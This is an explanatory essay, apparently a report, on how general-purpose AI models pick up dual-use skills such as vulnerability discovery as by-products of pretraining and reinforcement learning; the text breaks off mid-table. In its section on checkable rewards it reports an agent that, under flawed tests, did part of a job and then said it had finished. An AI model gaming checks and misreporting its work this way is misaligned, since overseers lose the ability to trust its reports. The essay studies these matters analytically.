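# How general-purpose AI models acquire dual-use capabilities as a by-product

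## What it means for a dangerous skill to be a by-product

Companies train general-purpose AI models on broad data and sell them for many kinds of work, such as writing software, analysing documents and answering scientific questions. The same training can give a model skills that are as useful to criminals as to customers. Governments and developers are particularly worried about models' ability to find software flaws that an attacker could use and to troubleshoot laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. Developers have sometimes trained models for such skills on purpose, but often the skills have been by-products of training for something else.

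An early example is GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI presented in 2020. Murati (2022), in *Language & Coding Creativity*, explained that OpenAI had built it only to predict the next word in a sequence, but that it could also translate, classify text and write computer code. Its ability to write short, simple programs alarmed almost nobody, but the *New York Times* (2021) reported that it surprised even the researchers who had built the system. The skill probably came from the training data, which was text from the internet. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) traces it to code that appeared in that data next to descriptions of what the code should do.

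In a little over a year, OpenAI turned this accidental skill into a product line by training for it deliberately. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took models from the GPT-3 family, trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and named the result Codex. They wrote 164 programming problems by hand, so that the answers would not already be in the training data, and counted a problem as solved only if the model's program passed a set of tests. On the first attempt, a GPT-3 model with 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) solved none of the problems, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. The extra training took about as much computing as the original training of that GPT-3 model.

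### How developers make a general-purpose model

Murati recalls that before general-purpose models, developers trained a separate model for each task, such as translation or grammar correction, on examples that people had labelled. A single general-purpose model replaces all of these. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages.

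In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. The training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" that can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. Developers train it to imitate good answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a math or programming problem and earns a reward if its answer passes an automatic check, such as running the code. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training.

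Developers can also wrap a model in software that lets it plan, use tools and act on a computer. The result is an agent. Where a plain chat model can describe a possible bug, an agent can run the program, see whether the bug is real and try again if it is not. (OpenAI has since recycled its old name for one of these. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that Codex was now a cloud-based software-engineering agent.)

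Post-training can affect how useful a model is for a dangerous subject even when the training doesn't cover that subject. The OpenAI paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that rewarding the answers people preferred made models more helpful and truthful. It also warned that a model better at following its user's intentions is easier to misuse.

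### Two meanings of "dual use"

In its older sense, "dual use" describes technology with both civilian and military uses, and export law relies on this meaning. The newer sense covers anything that can be used for benefit or harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) note in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the literature uses the term in both senses. The US National Research Council wrote a standard definition of each in 2004. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, a study of how AI moves between civilian and defence research, describes a recent shift towards the newer sense.

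The military and harmful senses of "dual-use" don't always cover the same cases. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026), in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, mention a brain scanner that assesses soldiers for blast injuries, a military use that few people would call harmful. A gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom does great harm without any military involvement.

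For general-purpose models, "dual-use" fits best in the sense of being usable for both benefit and harm, but that sense needs a limit. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that a kitchen knife can also serve good or bad ends, and nobody holds the manufacturer responsible for stabbings. They suggest requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. A dual-use capability is therefore a skill that serves beneficial ends and can also cause serious harm. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object to the term because people slide from the description to a moral verdict. The objection is fair, because the label only describes a skill, and whether anyone should build or restrict that skill takes a separate argument.

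### Splitting a skill into three parts

A model's skill in a domain is a by-product to the extent that the model would have had it even if its developer had made no effort to build skill there. Such efforts, called targeted development, include choosing data to raise skill in the domain, adding practice tasks, and designing the model specially for that domain. The skill that would remain without them comes from training aimed at other things and is called a spillover capability. Researchers call the underlying effect transfer, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

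As a sum:

*skill in D = baseline + spillover + targeted gain*

The baseline is the model's score in D before the training in question. For a new model, this is the score from guessing, which is often zero. When comparing two releases, it is the older release's score. Spillover is the difference between the baseline and the score the model would have had if its developer had ignored D. Targeted gain is the difference between that hypothetical score and the model's actual score.

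Codex is a useful example because Chen and colleagues published both ends of the comparison. The baseline was zero, and GPT-3, which stood in for the model with no effort aimed at programming, also scored zero. The targeted gain was therefore the full 28.8 percentage points. However, GPT-3 could write simple programs, a spillover that the test was too hard to detect.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training people use to bring out what a model can already do. When Chen and colleagues let Codex write 100 programs per problem instead of one, and counted a success if any of them passed, the unchanged model's score rose from 28.8% to 70.2%. Each term in the sum therefore holds only for a particular test and a given amount of effort in running it.

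GPT-J, a model half the size of Codex, is harder to classify. It solved 11.4% of the same problems at the first attempt, after training on a mixed collection of text of which 8% was code from GitHub. With the same data and score, much of that result would be targeted gain if the people who assembled the collection included the code to produce a better programmer, but it would be spillover if they included it as one more variety of human writing.

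Outsiders can rarely separate the terms. One obstacle is that the imagined model does not exist. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and nobody spends that much to build a second version with one ingredient missing. It is also unclear what the imagined model should be. The Codex training doubled the total computation, so the right comparison could be GPT-3 as it stood or GPT-3 after the same amount of additional training on ordinary text.

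Heavy targeted training can erase a spillover from earlier general training. Chen and colleagues found that Codex models that started from GPT-3, which already handled English well, learned faster than models trained from scratch but ended up no better at programming, possibly because the code dataset was so large. They had expected the head start to produce a better programmer. Someone who tests only the finished model will find no trace of the spillover.

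Economists faced a similar puzzle with goods that come from one process, such as wheat and straw. Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that one can find the separate cost of each only by varying the proportions, for example by producing slightly less straw with the same amount of wheat and measuring how much money that saves. A developer can do the equivalent by training two small models, one with the security material and one without. Outsiders have only the finished model and whatever the company discloses about its data.

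### Unwanted, foreseen or sought

Discussions of by-product skills tend to run together three situations that differ in what the developer knew and wanted.

Sometimes a model acquires a dangerous skill that nobody wanted, and the clearest example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help, though it did not show that they would. The usual measure of such help is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. The companies did want models that are good at biology, and the worry is that the ability to help make weapons comes with that skill.

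A developer may instead foresee a dangerous skill without seeking it. When Chen and colleagues examined Codex for misuse in 2021, they judged that it did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but they expected this to change with stronger models and called for continued study. OpenAI wanted to build a model that could program, and it could see that a good enough one might be useful to criminals. Much later, when it released the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI wrote that the model's cybersecurity skills were stronger than those of any earlier release and that the company was preparing for them to improve further. This shows that OpenAI foresaw the skills' growth, but not whether anyone had trained for them.

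Some skills that a developer seeks for defence are equally useful for attack, and many of these are in software security. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, this is where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made its largest reported advance. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into working unauthorised access or control. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and they often try to exploit it to prove that it is serious. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a conscientious maintainer or an attacker could send in the same words.

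Security skills have gone from a by-product of training to a deliberate target, much as programming did between GPT-3 and Codex. Anthropic lists them among the abilities that appear as models grow and that were not necessarily an explicit target of training. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, it began to build them on purpose. CyberScoop reported that the company focused on vulnerability discovery, patching and basic penetration testing (authorised practice attacks), which it expected to favour defenders, though it publicly acknowledged that these skills were dual-use. OpenAI did the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*. It was also the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity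 under its own risk framework, a precaution it took without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

From that point on, some of the skill comes from targeted training, so not all of it is a by-product. The published scores don't show how much. The main evidence that the rest is a by-product comes from the companies themselves, which may well prefer to say that nobody chose the dangerous part.

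### Why the skill costs a misuser so little

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, described goods with a "joint cost of production". Heating coal produces both gas and coke, and a producer who wanted only one would have to spend just as much. Marshall called such goods joint products. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Joint Supply* defines one of them as a by-product when demand for the other mainly determines how much capacity producers build.

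That describes a spillover capability rather well. Customers pay for programming, analysis and research help. Their demand determines how large a model the developer trains, and the same training run also produces the ability to find exploitable flaws. Someone who wanted only that ability and had to build it alone would face a bill like the one Bengio and colleagues describe. Instead, legitimate customers cover that bill, and the misuser pays for access, for eliciting the skill and for getting past the safeguards. The problem is worse with knowledge than with coke, because a thousand programmers can use a model all day without leaving any less of it for a thief.

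The analogy has limits, most of which come from Marshall himself. He thought it very rare for two joint products to cost exactly as much as one of them alone. Once a by-product has buyers, producers start to put effort into it. When wool from abroad grew plentiful, English farmers bred their sheep for meat and accepted worse wool. Codex and the turn to deliberate security training both fit this pattern. For a skill that developers now seek on behalf of defenders, Marshall's term "composite demand" fits better than "joint supply". Composite demand means that several groups want the same good. Here, one of those groups wants it for bad reasons and still benefits from what the defenders pay for.

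Marshall also noted that a producer has no reason to alter the amount of a worthless by-product unless getting rid of it costs money. Dangerous skills do cost developers money, because they call for safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set up safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced functions, and enforcement against abusers for GPT-5.3-Codex. Many developers also run safeguard classifiers, separate systems that detect risky requests and block or reroute them. These measures make misuse harder, so getting a skill from a model is "cheap" only compared with building the skill, and may still take considerable effort if the model is well guarded. But much of the harm from a successful attack falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, so the developer has less reason to pay for prevention than society has.

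Restrictions also make a model less useful to paying users, which *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. The tradeoff is steep when a model learns wanted and unwanted skills together, because a control that weakens the unwanted skill may also weaken the wanted one. Misusers can obtain a skill most easily from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download and run. The developer of such a model can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the resulting spread as irreversible.

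## How pretraining on broad text produces skills nobody selected

Most spillover capabilities begin in pretraining. The developer chooses the text, and the model learns whatever helps it predict that text, without anyone choosing the skills. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques used to target particular abilities mostly harness what a model has gained from learning to predict a very large corpus, even though they can make modern AI look like ordinary software.

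### What is in the text

Leading developers rarely publish their training text, but some older collections are public. GPT-J, the model whose programming skill was hard to classify, was trained on the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020. The Pile contains more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. Biomedical papers make up about 14%, scientific preprints 9%, code from GitHub 8% and question-and-answer forums 5%. The rest includes web pages, books, court opinions, patents and emails from Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt.

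Criminals could use a fair amount of the text in pretraining data, though hardly any of it is a manual for crime. Programmers who fix a flaw often leave a note explaining what caused it. Security researchers publish long write-ups of bugs they have found, and microbiology papers explain how the experiments were done.

Newer collections are far larger. *gpt oss*, OpenAI's report on two open-weight models from 2025, describes a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) focused on science, engineering, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI also filtered out some harmful text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

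Developers do select training text at the level of whole fields, and the selection matters a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public model design and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were tiny by industry standards, so the ratio may differ for leading models. But a developer who collects cleaner scientific papers to raise general scores will also improve skills that those papers teach but no benchmark covers.

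### From guessing the next word to learning a procedure

At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which has 201,088 entries in OpenAI's open-weight models. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.0. Training reduces the average penalty, called the "loss". *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that this average is also called cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity.

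Suppose the training text includes a proof that some number is even, which reads "n = 6k + 4, so n = 2(" and continues "3k + 2)". A model that has learned only the general form of proofs will predict some expression containing k. It might assign the right one a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 3.9 if the expression counts as a single token. A model trained on this exact proof many times could reproduce it from memory, but textbooks contain so many variations with other numbers that memorization fails on nearly all of them. A model that can halve 6 and 4 might assign the right expression a probability of 95% in each variation, for a penalty of 0.05.

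Bug reports work the same way. If a report contains a function that computes an average and then describes a crash on an empty list, the next sentence probably gives division by zero as the cause. A model can predict that sentence better if it can connect the code with its fault. That ability is also most of what a person needs to find such a fault.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, since prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. An ideal code uses one bit for a token to which the model assigned a probability of one half and three bits for a token to which it assigned one eighth, so better prediction reduces the number of bits needed to store the text. A model with far fewer parameters than its corpus has words cannot store everything word for word, so it predicts better by learning rules that cover many cases.

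This only explains why learning the procedure would help. A model might still rely on memorised facts and rough rules of thumb, so researchers have had to check what models learn. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the three-digit sums they had used as a test and found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. That is far too few to explain the largest model's roughly 80% accuracy. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests it was working out the sums rather than recalling them.

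Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced particular model outputs. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but almost never the answers to simple mathematical questions. For the mathematical questions, they instead showed how to solve problems of the same kind, often as code. This is fairly direct evidence that models learn procedures from text and apply them to new cases, although the estimates are approximate and the questions were easy.

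### What scaling laws predict

Loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more on training. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with a formula:

*L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

*L* is the loss on text from the same broad mixture as the training data, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer often has several reasonable next words to choose from. The term *A/N^α* is the extra loss from limited model size, and *B/D^β* is the extra loss from limited training text. *A* and *B* set how large these terms are, and *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

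The paper's estimates were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 21% of the size penalty, and doubling the text removes about 18% of the data penalty. Other researchers later refitted the same data and got somewhat different constants, including a higher *E*, but the same form of equation still fit.

DeepMind used the law to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.99. The two models took about the same amount of computing to train. Although their predicted losses differ by only 0.05, Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice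 exam covering 57 subjects.

The formula describes the average loss over all the text and has no terms for arithmetic, chemistry or software flaws. A particular skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in a million depends on some skill, and a model goes from hopeless to perfect on those tokens, which cuts the loss on each by 3. The average loss falls by 0.000003, too little to notice on a graph. But a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains ten million such tokens for the model to learn from.

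In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, an early and influential statement of the problem, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) argued that developers could forecast a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. They compared this with weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. They also thought the combination was commercially awkward, because predictable loss makes investing in a larger model safer while nobody knows quite what that model will be able to do.

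Some of those abilities go unnoticed until someone tries them. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger language models worked better as simple recommendation systems, despite very little explicit training data for the task. They also cite AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found inputs that made it discuss any subject they liked. The model still had its other abilities after the game's makers adapted it for one purpose.

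### The dispute over sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues also collected cases in which a skill appeared abruptly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters did little better than chance on MMLU, while the full-sized model scored 60%.

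In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They listed dozens of examples. The idea was alarming for safety because it meant that tests on a small model would give no warning of abilities that emerged in a larger one.

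In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Suppose a task has ten steps and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps succeed independently, the score is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
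|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Someone who measures single steps sees steady improvement. Someone who measures finished tasks sees almost nothing until about 80% and then a sudden rise.

When Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the jumps became gradual improvements. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large set of tests from which many of the reported cases came, appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only when the model rated the right option highest. They were able to produce "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing strict enough metrics.

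The scoring rule explains only part of the jump in GPT-3's results. If a three-digit sum counts as three independent digits, the scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of less than 22%, then 43%, then 93%, which is a gentler but still steep rise.

Later work has partly resolved the disagreement. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On several tests, performance stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level and then climbed, even under smooth scoring. Models of different sizes with equal loss performed about equally well. This suggests that some thresholds are real, though the models had similar training data and the threshold values do not apply to a different corpus.

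Forecasting has improved when researchers know which skill to look for. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes predicting GPT-4's success on a subset of Codex's 164 programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) found that extra training on a task brings out the ability in smaller models, which gives some advance notice of what a larger one will do. But many tasks are hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found a predictable trend for only 39% of the tasks.

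The Schaeffer argument explains the graphs well but is less convincing as reassurance. To use smooth scoring, a forecaster must first think of the skill and build a test for it, and nobody has done that for an unexpected by-product. Harsh scoring can also be the right choice, because a program or an exploit that is 90% correct may not run at all. A misuser who needs every step in a chain to work will see the sudden rise, even if each step has improved smoothly.

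### Whether code improves reasoning about other things

Code is the best-studied case in which training on one kind of text improves a model's skill with another. A program states each step explicitly and in order, so many researchers suspected that learning to predict code would help a model reason in ordinary language. To test whether it does, researchers train pairs of small models, one with code in its training data and one without. Comparing finished commercial models can't settle the question, because they differ in too many other ways.

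In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), an unusually large study of code in pretraining data, Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the amount of code, its quality and the stage of pretraining at which it was added. Compared with training on text alone, their best recipe raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by 8.2% and for world knowledge by 4.2%. These gains are relative, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54. Scores on programming tests rose twelvefold.

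In the sum, the twelvefold rise is targeted gain and the 8.2% is spillover. The spillover is modest, and it comes from a recipe the researchers had tuned to get the most from code. A model trained only on code did worse at ordinary-language reasoning than one trained only on text.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) got more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*. Adding code to a fixed amount of training pushes out ordinary text, so they ran one version of the experiment that kept the total fixed and another that kept all the text and added code. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a strict structure, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula, but it could hurt on tasks involving grammar or knowledge of the world.

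Both papers found that training on code improved structured reasoning, but their results differ on world knowledge. Differences in the training recipe could explain this. Aryabumi and colleagues trained many of their models on a lot of ordinary text after the code, which may have restored knowledge that the code displaced.

It is less clear exactly what carries over. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on code damaged in controlled ways. Because this training came after pretraining, the results are only indirect evidence. Across 3,331 experiments, damage to the code's structure hurt performance more than damage to its meaning, and pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code. If pretraining works similarly, models may benefit from any text that sets out steps in a regular form, including laboratory protocols and repair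 manuals, though the experiments didn't test those.

All of these models are small, and no developer has published a comparable experiment on a leading one. The results support the claim that text from one field can improve performance in another, but they do not show how much of a current model's skill at finding software flaws, for example, came from ordinary code and how much from security write-ups.

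### The pretraining record of 2026

For years, outsiders could only guess how pretraining was going inside the leading companies. In November 2026, Pachocki published loss figures for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed later model.

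If these losses are in natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. That increase seems small given that a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.76 corresponds to the 47% figure.

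METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that pretraining loss had recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. In the scaling formula, each doubling of resources reduces loss by less than the one before, so this acceleration means that OpenAI's resources grew much faster, its methods improved, or both.

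A fairly ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's figures give this some support. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but with a less distinct bend, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

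The measurement may also be flawed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which would shift the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample was small.

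Low pretraining loss is only part of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's models became much more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though its pretraining barely improved. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

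Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, improvements outside pretraining account for roughly half of recent progress.

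Loss can also change without a matching change in capability. According to Techkoll, two broad capability indices show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In December 2026, METR's researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which would let test scores rise while loss hardly moves.

Even with four years of figures, nobody can tell from the curve which particular skills a model will have. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Because OpenAI measured loss on code, the figures also provide little information about biology, and they can't be used to distinguish by-products from skills the company wanted. OpenAI's security skills are especially hard to classify because the curve bends in February 2026, the month the company released GPT-5.3-Codex,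 its first model trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities.

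## How training on checkable problems carries over to other fields

Ivanov estimates that methods other than pretraining account for about half of recent progress. One of the most important is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers run mostly on mathematics and programming problems. It matters for by-product skills partly because it often raises scores in fields that the training left out, although the effect is uneven.

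### How the algorithm works

Many published experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem with a checkable answer, the model writes a group of separate attempts, often 8 or 16, choosing its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A program checks each attempt and gives it a reward *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

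Next, the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, give the standard formula for this comparison, which is called the advantage:

*A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r*

Here *r_i* is the reward for attempt *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. (In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. A success counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the 16 attempts passes, its advantage is +3.87.

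Finally, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage less likely. Most versions also limit how much the model gains from moving any token's probability in a single update. The updated model then attempts other problems, and the cycle repeats.

The check usually covers only the final result, so a muddled attempt that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a careful one. But over thousands of problems, good methods reach right answers more often, so training reinforces them more.

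The main alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects worked solutions from people or a stronger model and trains the model to predict them word by word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that a model that learns from its own graded attempts can find a strategy that appears in no demonstration, such as an extra step to verify a result. The next update will then reinforce that strategy.

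### Why developers chose mathematics and programming

Checking answers in mathematics and programming takes almost no effort. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a training collection that covers six fields. For mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, allowing for differences in notation. For programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Science answers can take many forms, so a second language model judges them.

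Good problems are also easier to find in mathematics and programming. After removing duplicates and problems that were too easy or looked faulty, Cheng and colleagues kept about a third of their 162,000 mathematics problems but less than 2% of their 232,000 science questions. They filtered the science questions more strictly because both the questions and the judge were less reliable.

The other reason is that customers pay for coding help. Yao and colleagues note that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have quickly become central to software engineering. A developer that trains a model to fix bugs therefore gets both dependable training rewards and a better product.

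Automatic checks still often go wrong. Yao and colleagues reviewed a public collection of computer-generated tasks for training agents and found that more than 60% had at least one flaw, such as a test that was too weak. Flawed checks can train an agent to behave badly. In one of their early runs, which gave credit for passing some of the tests, the agent learned to do part of a job and then say it had finished.

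### The exploration barrier

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. The same happens if every attempt succeeds, but then the model has little left to learn. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a model almost never solves the "dead zone". On the paper's set of hard problems, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts.

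If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Average attempts until a group contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |

A model that starts with a 10% success rate on a task reaches its first useful group about 50 times sooner than one that starts at 0.1%. Training on other tasks can produce that head start. If a task has five independent steps and the model's success rate on each rises from 25% to 63%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A developer who makes a model generally more reliable at programming may produce such a jump without ever giving it the task.

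A toy experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can stall when a model never succeeds by chance. The model had to find a passcode of three colours. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model succeeded on 60% of attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero. A person would have ruled out the failed combinations and tried others, but GRPO doesn't record failures, so each new group may repeat them.

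A model that has all the component skills may still be unable to combine them, even after reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to increase its first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then had no effect on two of the models but raised the third's success rate to about 48%. According to its training logs, the third model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start improving.

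Developers can also get past this barrier by giving the model full or partial solutions. Qu gave one of the stuck models 100 worked examples of combined operations, which raised its success rate from zero to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, reinforcement learning raised the rate from 75% to 99%. *Max Out GRPO Signal* describes another method, in which the model receives the beginning of a correct solution and has to finish it. Both methods require known solutions, which may not exist for the hardest problems.

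The barrier makes it harder to divide a skill into spillover and targeted gain. If a developer adds a little security training to a strong programming model and its hacking scores rise sharply, the whole increase counts as targeted gain, even though the same training might have done nothing for a weaker model. Attacks on a test system are easy to check automatically, so security training can begin to work once general programming skill produces the first few successes. Some outsiders suspect this happened with Claude Mythos Preview.

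### Which fields gain from training in another

In the clearest experiments, researchers train a model in one field and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, and another learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions to the same problems. The scores are percentages:

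| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

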